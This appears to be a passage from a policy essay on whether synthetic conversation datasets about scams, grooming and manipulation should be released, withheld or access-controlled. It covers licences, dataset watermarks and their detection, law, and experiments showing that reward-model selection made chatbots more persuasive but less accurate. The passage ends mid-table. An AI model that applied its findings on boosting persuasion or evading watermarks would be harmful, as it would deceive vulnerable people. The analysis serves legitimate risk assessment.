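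This seriously challenges the assumption that openness always helps defenders, but it is a weaker objection to publishing ordinary group talk. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to produce it themselves. For a synthetic corpus, that would be somebody who can fine-tune a model and run it through fake accounts but can't get a model to write conversations. There can't be many such people, because prompting a model is easier than fine-tuning one.

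The same reasoning weakens some of the claims for openness. Shevlane and Dafoe note that large technology companies, which often have to build the defences, are also the defenders most likely to make discoveries themselves. They also warn against judging misusers only by the most capable, since publication may help weaker ones. So secrecy favours well-funded misusers as well as well-funded researchers, and openness helps small operators as well as small universities. For synthetic group conversations, though, releasing the data probably has little effect on security either way, so the decision can rest on the ordinary scientific benefits, which Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out of their framework.

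### Cheap text and expensive labels

Publishing a corpus is more useful to honest researchers than to misusers, even when anyone can generate a similar one for very little money. Researchers need the same conversations to check a published result, and two teams have to test their moderation programs on the same data to find out whose is better. A misuser can make do with any reasonably good set of conversations.

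That advantage shrinks when the valuable part of a dataset is human work. If paid annotators have marked which messages are manipulative, someone misusing the data saves as much labour as a researcher.

The argument that anyone could cheaply regenerate the data mostly fails for outcome-labelled dialogue, because a model can't supply real people's changes of opinion. At the rates that Tsirmpas and colleagues assume, paying 10,000 people for a quarter of an hour each would cost about $40,000. A government could easily afford that, and a fraudster who already runs a chatbot could record which victims pay. But there are plausibly many people in the Goldilocks zone, who could train a reward model but couldn't collect the labels. Supporters of open release can still argue that researchers need this data to study manipulation, and that secrecy would leave the data to governments and large companies.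 They would then have to show that these benefits outweigh a real marginal risk, which is much harder than arguing that there is hardly any risk.

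## The case for withholding the data

Some researchers think that synthetic conversations about abuse should not be public. Johansson, Bright and colleagues (2024) make the general argument in *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*, written for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. They are enthusiastic about synthetic data because it can spare people from handling real abuse and fill gaps in scarce datasets. But data made for online safety research often contains a lot of harmful material, and they worry that somebody could use it to produce and spread more. They therefore recommend that makers share it only with trusted parties who have a legitimate need.

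The evidence for withholding the data comes from related problems. A researcher trained a model on posts from the forum 4chan and let it post there. The security company Check Point reported people using ChatGPT to improve malware. In one experiment, people couldn't tell tweets by OpenAI's GPT-3 from human ones. Jihadology, a research archive of jihadist material, faced accusations that it helped the material spread.

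None of these cases involved a published synthetic corpus. The forum posts and the jihadist material were real, and the ChatGPT and GPT-3 cases needed no released dataset. The examples show that people misuse language models, and perhaps research archives too. They make it reasonable to predict that someone would misuse a synthetic corpus, but they don't prove it.

Johansson and colleagues also want to control the models that can generate harmful datasets, which is much harder than controlling the datasets themselves. They note that Meta's first LLaMA model leaked through 4chan, which ended any real control over its use. Far better models are now free to download, so withholding a dataset mainly protects data that a model can't easily generate.

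### A decision that cannot be reversed

A maker can't take back a corpus after publishing it, as the copied Bluesky posts showed. Waiting is therefore valuable if the maker might learn something in the meantime, since they can still publish later.

Suppose publishing a corpus would bring 10 units of benefit a year for five years, but has a 10% chance of causing 300 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 50 − 30 = 20 units on average. If a year of study would show whether the corpus is harmful, the maker could wait and publish only in the 90% of cases where it is safe. That would leave four years of benefits, worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 units on average, so waiting is better even though publishing now would do more good than harm on average. If the maker would learn nothing in that year, waiting is worth only 40 − 30 = 10 units.

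The argument for delaying release depends on somebody studying the risk during the delay. It works best for questions that an experiment could settle, such as whether a model becomes more persuasive after training on the data. The argument also depends on how long the data stays useful. Conversations written by a 2024 model become less useful for misuse as newer models write better ones. Records of how real people responded to persuasion probably stay useful longer.

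### What a finished corpus saves

Generating text is cheap, but a finished corpus also saves a misuser the work of finding and fixing its mistakes. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026), for example, presents 3,201 synthetic conversations covering eight kinds of smishing, or fraud by text message. The victims are simulated people aged 65 to 85, and each conversation is labelled with how the attempt turned out. An audit found mismatches in 49.8% of the initial labels, and the researchers relabelled 1,594 conversations. A misuser who generated a similar dataset and skipped the audit might have bad labels on half of it without noticing.

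A cleaned corpus most helps people who can fine-tune a model but lack the skill or patience to build a dataset they can trust. They presumably outnumber the people who can fine-tune a model but can't get one to generate conversations.

This advantage is shrinking, though, because models can do much of the labelling. Kazemi and colleagues had GPT-4o label bullying messages as harmful or harmless. Its agreement with human experts was 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.69 between human annotators. GPT-4o was poor at recognising defamation, but the humans' agreement on defamation was no better than chance. Newer models can probably do more of this work, but they can't record how real people react. Even the outcome labels in the smishing dataset describe only simulated victims.

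### Who bears the harm

If somebody trains a manipulative bot on these corpora, older people, teenagers and victims of domestic abuse are the most likely to suffer, and they had no say in the release. The makers get credit for publishing a dataset but bear little of the risk, so they have good reason to demand more confidence in its safety than if they were risking only their own interests.

Ethics review may not prevent the misuse of synthetic data. When researchers collect real conversations, an ethics board can ask whether the participants consented and how the researchers will protect them. A synthetic corpus has no participants, so a review designed around them could easily miss the people a misuser would target.

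But likely victims also lose out if withholding leads to worse detectors, so the interests of a teenager who might be groomed don't obviously favour secrecy. This argument is stronger as a reason for makers to consult organisations that represent likely victims than as evidence of what those organisations would decide.

### Small releases together

Scam dialogues show how releases can accumulate. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes three synthetic sets that researchers already use. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) presents another public collection, part real and part model-written, which covers eight families of scam. The smishing researchers plan to release their data too. Together, these makers are building a broad library of examples for fraudsters, though no single maker chose to do so. Each can truthfully say that a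 new dataset adds little to what is already public, and that argument gets stronger with every release.

A second dataset of synthetic refund calls mostly repeats the first, so releasing more datasets like it soon adds little harm. The combined harm is a greater concern when datasets contain different kinds of information, such as realistic characters in one and a record of which arguments changed people's minds in another.

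*ConVAWG* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combined resources in this way for an honest purpose. It used a public collection of invented characters, official crime statistics and 410 published reviews of domestic homicides to create realistic dialogues about violence against women and girls. A misuser could also combine public resources. However, this accumulation is a reason for the whole field to adopt a common rule, because one maker who withholds the twentieth scam corpus achieves very little while nineteen others remain online.

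### What researchers have held back

Lyu and colleagues took their characters from Persona Hub, which the Chinese company Tencent created. It contains about a billion short descriptions of invented people, such as a nurse who gives injections to children. A model can write a conversation between two of them, and varied personas could help a network of fake accounts sound like different people.

Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, initially released only 200,000 personas, or 0.02% of the collection. The risk they discussed most was that somebody could use the personas to question a strong model about almost everything and train a rival on the answers. In their own experiment, a small model trained on 1.07 million maths problems created with the personas scored 64.9% on a standard test, about level with a preview version of GPT-4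 Turbo. Their second, briefer warning, the only one of the two with much relevance to social bots, was that varied personas bring varied writing styles, which makes machine text harder to recognise and could worsen misinformation.

Tencent released another 370 million personas in February 2025, and the updated paper still carries both warnings. By then the supply of personas was growing anyway. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists two other public collections of about a million personas each. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes a collection of 8.3 billion, with one million released, and *MetaPersona* (2026) reports that creating the personas for a task costs under $0.50. *Persona Generators* (2026) includes a warning that personas on demand could help people create bots or run disinformation campaigns. If personas on demand can help with this, keeping one stored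 collection private offers little protection.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) withheld much more in *StagePilot*: the full code, the trained model, the prompts and the dataset. They offer access only to trusted parties whose identity they have checked. They simulated conversations between a groomer and a teenager, with a model playing each part, as a step towards a tool that teaches young people to recognise grooming. The danger is that a program that plays a groomer convincingly in a lesson might also do so with a real child.

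Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the dual-use risk of their 6,000 dialogues, some of which show stalking and coercive control. They share the data only under an agreement that they can revoke, but they are making the code public. Restricting the data still has a purpose even though other people can use the code to generate similar dialogues, because human annotators also rated the originals and the code can't reproduce their ratings.

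Kazemi and colleagues posted *SynBullying* on a public page, although their ethics section recommends limiting access to researchers and practitioners who work on bullying detection and related tasks. Their paper also prints the instructions they used to generate the conversations, so the recommendation does little to limit who can get the data or generate more like it.

Experiments with *SynBullying* suggest one benefit of releasing such data. Kazemi and colleagues trained a classifier on conversations that real teenagers had role-played. It scored 68 out of 100 at finding harmful messages in other role-played conversations, but only 38 in those written by GPT-4o. Anyone who builds a detector can now use the public data to check whether it has the same weakness.

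The synthetic data was much less useful for training. Classifiers trained only on synthetic conversations scored between 49 and 53 on role-played conversations, and adding synthetic conversations to the role-played training data barely changed the result. A bully bot trained on *SynBullying* might also learn unrealistic bullying, though imitating bullies is a different task from detecting them.

### How much withholding protects

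Many of these corpora are easy to replace. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) describes 902 scam conversations, most of them generated with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far less capable than today's models. Someone planning misuse may not even need synthetic examples. The existing LoveFraud02 collection contains 83 real romance-fraud conversations with nearly 52,000 messages. For *StagePilot*, An and colleagues started from public chat logs between groomers and decoys, and *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of grooming research, lists several such sources. Withholding *StagePilot* therefore protects what the team added to the logs, above all the trained model, but not the logs.

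Publishing the prompts can also undo much of the benefit of withholding data. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, includes the prompts for its simulated conversations in Chinese and English so that others can reproduce them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which measures how manipulative chatbots change people's beliefs, also prints its prompts in full. A reader could use these prompts to build a similar chatbot, but would have to recruit new participants to learn how people respond to it. Anyone deciding what to withhold should therefore consider the prompts, the conversations and the human responses separately.

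Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders can check the labels in *SynBullying*, and *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) compares *SynBullying*'s conversations with authentic ones. But nobody can rerun the *StagePilot* experiments in full without its makers' approval. If half the labels in a private dataset were wrong, as they initially were in the smishing dataset, the mistake might never be found.

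Another weakness is that makers judge the risk of their own data. They may underestimate it because they want to publish, or exaggerate it to protect a commercial advantage. They also decide very differently about similar material. Lyu and colleagues restrict their abuse dialogues, while the smishing researchers plan to release both their conversations and the software that generated them. Neither choice is clearly unreasonable, but makers don't seem to be applying a common standard.

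Voluntary restraint works badly when many teams hold similar data. If ten teams each independently have a 10% chance of deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the team most optimistic about release effectively decides for everyone. Withholding is much more likely to work when only one or two teams have the data and it is expensive to collect.

Supporters of withholding can reply that even if other people eventually rebuild a corpus, a delay of several months could let platforms test and improve their detectors. Computer security researchers do something similar when they tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public. But defenders need the data during the delay to do this work. A small early release may be enough. Tencent, for example, released its first 200,000 personas about eight months before the larger set, and those would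 have been plenty for testing whether a detector could handle varied writing styles.

### Where the case is strongest

The case for withholding data is strongest for dialogues labelled with their outcomes, because prompting can't replace them and few teams have many of them. Even for this data, withholding would mainly stop people who would misuse it but lack the means to collect their own.

The case for withholding is next strongest for dialogues that imitate a specific abuse, mainly because the possible harm is so serious. For grooming, even a small reduction in risk could justify considerable inconvenience to researchers. A model trained to play the groomer is also more dangerous than the text it learned from. The case is weaker for common scams, since so many examples are already public.

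Conversation collections labelled with manipulation tactics pose an intermediate misuse risk. The labels save a misuser some work, but a capable model can supply many of the same labels, and nobody has shown that the labelled tactics succeed with real people.

The case for withholding ordinary group conversations is weak. Publishing them is as irreversible as publishing any other data, but that matters little if the text is mostly harmless and easy to regenerate. They might still be part of a larger training set, but they are the easiest part to replace.

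## The case for controlled access and how well its instruments work

Supporters of controlled access propose matching the terms of release to the risk of each corpus. Anyone could download ordinary group conversations, while only people the maker had checked could get a record of how real people responded to persuasion. The principle is hard to object to, but applying it requires someone to judge the risk correctly, keep the data from the wrong people, notice leaks and be able to respond to them.

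### From staged release to a gradient

The idea goes back at least to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between stages, outside researchers tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text and whether extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI considered the model's output safe to share even while it withheld the larger versions, and it published a large sample so that people could build detectors.

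By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay could not have lasted much longer anyway, because in August two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full model, which they trained with about $50,000 of computing.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, described options ranging from fully closed to fully open, with staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface and downloadable release in between. Some of these work poorly for datasets. A company can let people question a model without handing it over, but most researchers can't do much with conversations they aren't allowed to read. The nearest equivalent for a dataset is for its maker to keep the conversations and run other people's detectors on them, which helps people test a detector but not train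 one.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) adds that availability isn't the same as access, because people also need the hardware and skill to use what they download. This makes even an open model somewhat hard to use. A corpus is much easier to use because it's a text file that opens on any laptop. Perhaps for this reason, the strictest makers of conversation data in 2026 control who receives the file. *StagePilot* requires identity checks, and *ConVAWG* uses a revocable agreement.

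### Self-assessment

The makers of a corpus usually rate its risk themselves. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing about how they handle this responsibility, advertising on Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit from April to June 2022. Of 256 participants, 48 gave complete responses. Of those 48, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, the largest group (31.8%) said they took no steps. Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse.

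These figures are rough. With 48 respondents, the margin of error is about ±12 percentage points for the 77% and ±14 for the 46%. The 31.8% can't be a share of 48 people, so presumably fewer answered that question (14 out of 44 would fit). Only three respondents worked in Asia and one in Africa. Kaffee and colleagues suspect that people interested in misuse were more likely to finish the survey. If so, it probably makes the field look more careful than it was. But the survey closed five months before ChatGPT appeared, and researchers may well think about misuse more now.

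Respondents mostly considered misuse while planning a project or writing it up, and less after submitting the paper. This timing suits datasets poorly, because their makers often can't judge the risk until the data exists.

Kaffee and colleagues turned the results into a checklist of eight questions for authors to answer while planning a project and again before publication. One is about whether they have stated the work's purpose. Four are about whether anyone could use the work for surveillance or military purposes, to harm or oppress a group, or to manipulate people, for example through disinformation. The other three are about whether they used available resources to limit misuse, received ethics training that covered it, and had an ethics board review the work for dual use.

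The manipulation question doesn't distinguish between conversation corpora. An honest maker would have to answer yes both for Penzo and colleagues' arguments about the death penalty and for a record of which arguments changed people's minds. It would be much more useful to ask whether the data records how real people reacted, and how hard it would be for someone else to make something equally good.

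The question about ethics boards may be more useful, but it requires a board willing to look beyond a study's participants. Only 37.5% of respondents felt positive about their institution's support. Kaffee and colleagues regard the checklist as a starting point. It probably most helps makers who haven't thought about misuse at all, and there seem to be a fair number of them.

### Gates

Some access controls are easy to satisfy. *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes about 90,000 ChatGPT conversations scraped from a sharing service before its programming interface shut down. To download them, a visitor has to log in, accept conditions and share contact information. These requirements might discourage a casual visitor, but someone who plans to run fake accounts can presumably use one to meet them.

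Checking applicants' identities is stricter and costs more, because someone has to read applications for as long as the data remains useful, possibly long after the project's funding ends. Strict checks also favour people with a university address, since others, such as volunteer moderators, may have no easy way to prove a legitimate need.

Access controls promised in a paper can also be missing from the release. *WILDCHAT-50M* presents a dataset of replies from more than 50 models to the messages in WildChat, an earlier collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. In its impact statement, the paper promises to require approval before access and to use a licence that forbids certain uses. But the notice in the code repository puts the project's own code and data under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, and leaves other people's data under its original terms.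 The public list of the project's datasets also shows no approval step, though an individual dataset's page could still impose one.

The conflict may well be an oversight. But because the access restriction appears only in the paper, a user who relied on the Apache notice could reasonably believe that training an undisclosed bot on the new replies broke no rule.

### Licences, copies and derived data

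The licence promised in *WILDCHAT-50M* is one of the ImpACT licences from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which set terms according to risk. AI2 rates each dataset or model as low, medium or high risk. At every level, users may use the data internally and build on it. They may share low-risk data and anything they make from it. With medium-risk data they may share only what they make, and with high-risk data they may share neither.

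AI2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) forbids generating or spreading posts, tweets or chatbot messages without clearly disclosing that a machine wrote them. That covers social bots almost by definition. It doesn't cover a manipulative chatbot that admits to being an AI, and none of the license's other prohibitions clearly does. A developer worried about manipulation would have to add a clause against it.

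Enforcement falls to AI2. If a user breaks the terms, AI2 can send written notice and end the licence if the user doesn't fix the problem within 30 days. The user must then delete every copy. For forbidden uses, AI2 can also name the offender publicly and ask a court to stop them. These powers would worry a company or a university but mean little to an anonymous operator abroad, whom AI2 would first have to identify. The standard text covers only data that AI2 created or compiled, so it's unclear who would enforce it for a New York University team that borrowed the text.

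Controlling what people derive from the data is harder. Under AI2's plain-language summary, a model trained on any of the data is a derivative, so the restrictions should also apply to the model. But the legal text defines derivatives by reference to US copyright law, and whether a trained model is a derivative work of its training data is unsettled. The copyright claim is even weaker for synthetic conversations, because the US Copyright Office doesn't recognise copyright in text that a machine wrote without enough human authorship. The maker may then have to rely on contract alone.

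A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Hartford's *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* applies this to text from ChatGPT, arguing that the terms bind the user who accepted them but don't "stick" to the data when somebody else receives it. This is a personal blog post, not legal authority, but it identifies a real difficulty. AI2 tries to solve it by requiring anyone who shares low-risk data, or derivatives in the low and medium tiers, to pass on the restrictions in an enforceable agreement. If one person shares the material without that agreement, later recipients may not be bound.

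Copies of a dataset spread indirectly even when nobody means any harm. UMass Unity's *Wildchat*, an entry in a university computing cluster's catalogue, lists a copy of WildChat that came from a third party's upload in July 2024. To recall the data, AI2 would have to know about the upload, the cluster and everyone who had copied from either.

Makers of a dataset can loosen its licence terms much more easily than they can tighten them. AI2 released Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models, under an ImpACT licence in August 2023. Eight months later it announced in *Making a switch* (2024) that it was moving Dolma to a permissive licence, because researchers had found unexpected uses that needed more flexibility. The new terms applied even to copies that people had already downloaded. Tightening the terms would not have worked this way, at least under the high-risk ImpACT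 licence, which states that later changes don't affect data a user already has. A maker who is unsure about a corpus should therefore probably start with strict terms, though the Dolma case suggests that these hinder legitimate work.

### Marking the data

A licence is more useful if the dataset's maker can tell when somebody has broken it. One way to detect this is to put a hidden statistical pattern in the data and look for traces of it in other people's models.

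A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a scheme in which a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a different, random-looking set of "green" tokens from the vocabulary at each step. The software makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. A reader doesn't notice, but anyone with the key can count them. One sample passage contained 28 green tokens, where a human writer would have used about 9.

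Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's pattern. Watermarked text contains more green tokens than it otherwise would, so a model that learns to imitate it also favours them slightly, even if its developer doesn't know about the watermark.

To test a suspect model, the maker collects a large number of tokens that it has written or predicted. Let T be the number of tokens, g the number that are green and γ the share of the vocabulary that is green at each step. If the model never trained on the marked data, each token has probability γ of being green. The expected number of green tokens is then γT, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above the expected one:

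z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ = 0.5 and the maker counts 5,150 green tokens out of 10,000. The expected number is 5,000 and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50, so z = 150/50 = 3. A model that had never seen the data would score 3 or higher about once in 740 tests.

The excess here is only 1.5 percentage points, so the test needs a lot of text. With the same 51.5% green but only 1,000 tokens, z would be 0.95, and a z at least that high happens by luck about one time in six. Sander and colleagues mostly aim for a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and reaching it at that percentage would take about 20,000 tokens.

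The formula works only if the tokens are independent, and repetition can break that independence. As *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains, a model may reproduce a green phrase because it is copying its prompt, not because it was trained on watermarked text. Sander and colleagues therefore score each sequence only once and skip those already in the prompt. When they also scored phrases from the prompt, the version of the test that uses only a model's written output wrongly flagged, with extremely high confidence, models that had not been trained on the data.

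### What a watermark test needs

Detection depends heavily on the maker's access to the suspect model. With open access, the maker can run the model and inspect its prediction for every next token, while closed access shows only the text the model writes. In the experiments by Sander and colleagues, testers who didn't know which watermarked texts a developer had used needed 5% of the training data to carry the watermark to meet the one-in-100,000 standard with open access, and about 10% with closed access. Testers who had the exact training texts needed only 1% with either kind of access. The maker of a published corpus has those texts, so the 1% figure is more applicable, provided the misuser trained on most of the corpus.

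Closed access also requires far more text. Sander and colleagues generated about 1.5 million tokens and scored 600,000 of them. They estimate that this amounts to about 10,000 questions to the model.

Later methods aim to work with closed access alone. In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewrite a dataset with a keyed watermark before release. They then score only the tokens that were hardest to predict, because a watermark influences those most. They report finding the trace on every combination of model and dataset in their main test.

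In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) use pairs of words instead. They pick 250 pairs at random, such as "below" and "prevent", and have GPT-5 make small edits so that the two words appear in the same item more often. Then they generate 20,000 pieces of text with the suspect model and check whether the secret pairs occur together more often than other pairs. Because the pairs are random, a model that wasn't trained on the data would favour them only by chance, so the limit on false alarms holds for any model.

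In 60 closed-access trials at a looser standard of one false alarm in 20, Huang and colleagues detected their own watermark 58 times, Zhang and colleagues' 36 times and Sander and colleagues' 10 times. Both later teams found their own method best, so an independent comparison would be welcome. The signal weakened as marked text became a smaller share of the training data. At 3.3%, the typical result still passed for all four models, but at 0.7% it passed only for the two larger ones.

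In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead add passages about an invented entity for a model to memorise. Huang and colleagues object that this distorts the content. The objection matters less for a synthetic conversation corpus because its speakers are already invented.

### Where watermarks fall short

Further training can weaken or remove a watermark. Sander and colleagues took a model that carried traces of a watermark and trained it again on human-written text. The probability of getting their result by chance rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still very strong evidence. However, *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models that had learned to watermark their own output lost the ability after fine-tuning on normal text. The results probably differ because Sander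 and colleagues were looking for a much fainter trace with a more sensitive test.

Huang and colleagues don't claim that their mark would survive a complete rewrite of the data. This is less damaging than it sounds, because somebody willing to rewrite a whole corpus could generate a new one about as easily. Makers also have to add these marks before release, which is a more serious limit because they can't mark the copies of existing corpora that people already have. And a misuser who generates private data won't use anyone's mark.

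The tests also suit manipulative chatbots better than social bots. An investigator can ask a chatbot in a public app thousands of questions. A social bot doesn't take questions on demand, so the investigator may have only its posts. At 50 tokens each, 600,000 tokens would be 12,000 posts, and the investigator would have to know that they all came from the same model. None of these teams tested group conversations. They mostly used exam questions, instructions with answers, and other single-author text.

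Watermarks could make controlled access more useful. Zhang and colleagues showed that when each dataset is marked with a different key, the watermark test can identify which dataset a model was trained on. A dataset's maker might give each approved applicant a differently marked copy and trace a leak to its source. This would need a strict standard of proof. If the maker tested one model against the keys of 200 innocent recipients and accused anyone whose key gave a z-score above 3, the chance of at least one false accusation would be about 24%. Even a correct match would identify only the person whose copy leaked, who might not be the person who misused it.

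### What the law reaches

Current law regulates the use of manipulative bots much more than the data used to train them. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest example. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that do significant harm by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

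A chatbot that manipulated pensioners out of their savings would very likely break these rules. A network of social bots that made an opinion look popular might not break them, because significant harm to anyone in particular would be hard to show. Neither ban covers publishing a corpus, because a dataset isn't an AI system.

Article 50 requires providers to design systems that talk directly to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it's obvious. This probably covers most social bots, including those people build for their own use. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The Act set these duties to start in August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed giving providers more time to mark the output of systems already on the market.

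The marking duty could affect datasets indirectly. If the model that generates a corpus adds a suitable watermark, a model trained on that corpus may carry a trace of the watermark. But the company that runs the first model, not the researcher who published the conversations, would hold the key used to detect it.

The Act comes closest to regulating training data when it requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. The rules for these providers would rarely apply to someone who fine-tunes a small model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 80,000 of Penzo and colleagues' conversations, with three passes over the data, would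 use less than a hundred-thousandth of its original training computing.

American states have narrower rules. California's bot law, which took effect in 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. It covers public websites and apps of any size, and operators can comply by disclosing the bot. An undisclosed bot that argued about abortion without trying to influence a vote would probably be legal. Maine's 2025 law requires disclosure when a chatbot used in trade could mislead a consumer into thinking it's human. New York and California also require disclosure from companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. None of these laws restricts publishing conversations that someone could use to train a bot.

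Data protection and copyright law apply to datasets, but they protect the people whose words are in the data, not the people a bot might later deceive. Neither applies much to a corpus with invented speakers. Dataset makers, their institutions and the sites that host the files therefore mostly decide who gets access.

### The questions that divide the three views

People who favor open release, withholding or controlled access could agree on everything so far and still disagree about how to handle a given corpus, because they expect different answers to some factual questions.

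The two sides disagree about whether training on conversations gives a bot abilities that prompting doesn't. If it doesn't, restricting access inconveniences researchers for no benefit. If training adds a lot, but only when the data records real people's reactions, makers should control that data and release the rest. If ordinary synthetic conversations are enough to make a bot noticeably more persuasive, the case for withholding them becomes much stronger, and the risk they pose, which now seems low, would need to be reassessed.

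Advocates of open release expect published conversations to improve detectors more than they improve bots, while opponents expect misusers to train their bots to evade those detectors. A detector that works on a released corpus but fails on new bots would be weak evidence for open release.

The harm also depends on how much these bots influence people. A small improvement matters little if bots hardly change anyone's mind or behaviour, but it could matter a great deal in a chatbot that is already good at getting lonely people to send money. Their influence may well differ between public argument and private conversation, and if it does, the rules for the data should differ too.

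Finally, controlling a corpus won't stop real operators if they do well enough with commercial chatbots or downloaded models, however dangerous the corpus looks. If some operators do train on published conversations, a watermark could provide direct evidence of it, but only if makers start marking their data before they release it.

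## Whether training on conversations makes an agent more persuasive

Training on conversations can make a chatbot more persuasive, but how much depends heavily on what the data records. In the largest experiments with people, training chatbots to predict which replies would succeed helped a good deal, but having them imitate successful conversations barely made a difference. Researchers who train models on conversations between models often report bigger gains, but they mostly measure these with other models rather than people.

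### A test with real people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run with adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments had 76,977 participants, but this counts some people more than once, and there were 42,357 separate individuals. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. A persuasive effect of 5 therefore means that the chatbot moved opinion by an average of five points out of 100.

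The second experiment compared two ways of learning from past conversations. The researchers had tens of thousands of chats from the first experiment, each labelled with the participant's opinion before and after. For fine-tuning, they picked 9,270 of the most persuasive chats and trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate them.

For outcome prediction, the researchers trained a reward model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict from the conversation so far how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn the chatbot drafted 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted change. Some participants talked to a chatbot that used both methods, and others to one that used neither.

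Without fine-tuning or the reward model, the Llama models had an average persuasive effect of 7.3 points. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The reward model added 2.32 points, an increase of almost a third. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, making that Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

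The estimate for fine-tuning is fairly precise. Its p-value of 0.23 implies a standard error of about 0.22 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7. Fine-tuning might have helped slightly, but the experiment rules out a gain close to the reward model's.

Every training conversation was between a real person and a chatbot, so neither result directly measures the effect of training on purely synthetic conversations. But the test favoured imitation, because the researchers had chosen examples in which the participant's opinion moved. Ordinary synthetic conversations come with no evidence that they changed anyone's opinion, so there is little reason to expect imitating them to work better.

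### Why imitation and outcome prediction differ

A conversation can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot wrote. The listener may already have been wavering, or may have carelessly answered the second question about their views. Successful conversations therefore contain many mediocre arguments, and a model fine-tuned on them learns to imitate those too.

Suppose a chatbot uses two arguments equally often, one that persuades 20% of listeners and one that persuades 15%. The better argument will appear in 57% of the successful conversations (0.20 / 0.35). A model that imitates those conversations will use it 57% of the time, which raises the success rate only from 17.5% to 17.9%. If a reward model reliably scores the better argument higher, it can be used to select that argument every time, which raises the rate to 20%. A reward model can also be trained on the failed conversations,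 which fine-tuning on successes discards.

Real reward models are much less accurate than this, and they can only choose among the drafts they get. The experiment also didn't compare the two methods on equal terms. The reward model learned from six times as many conversations, and it applied GPT-4o's judgement to every reply from the smaller Llama, a much weaker model.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could use these training techniques to build highly persuasive systems that bypass a company's safeguards. But their own reward model ran through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI can close an account, so a misuser would need to build one on a downloadable model. That is probably feasible with the open models of late 2026, but the experiment didn't test it.

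With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't make the models significantly more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues think information is the main reason these chatbots persuade people. When they compared different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the 1.15 extra claims made with the reward model would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added. The reward model must have responded to something besides the number of claims, perhaps which claims suited the person.

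In one condition, the researchers explicitly told the larger Llama to use made-up information. Its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive (the estimated effect was 0.73 points lower, which could be chance). The falling accuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of making many claims than the cause of the persuasion. A developer who rewards only persuasion may still get a less truthful chatbot without intending to.

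### Training compared with prompting

The marginal risk of releasing the data depends on what a misuser could do without it, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested several of the alternatives to using such data. The comparisons in the table have different starting points, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Change | Points added | Conversation data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama on successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) | 9,270 persuasive conversations |
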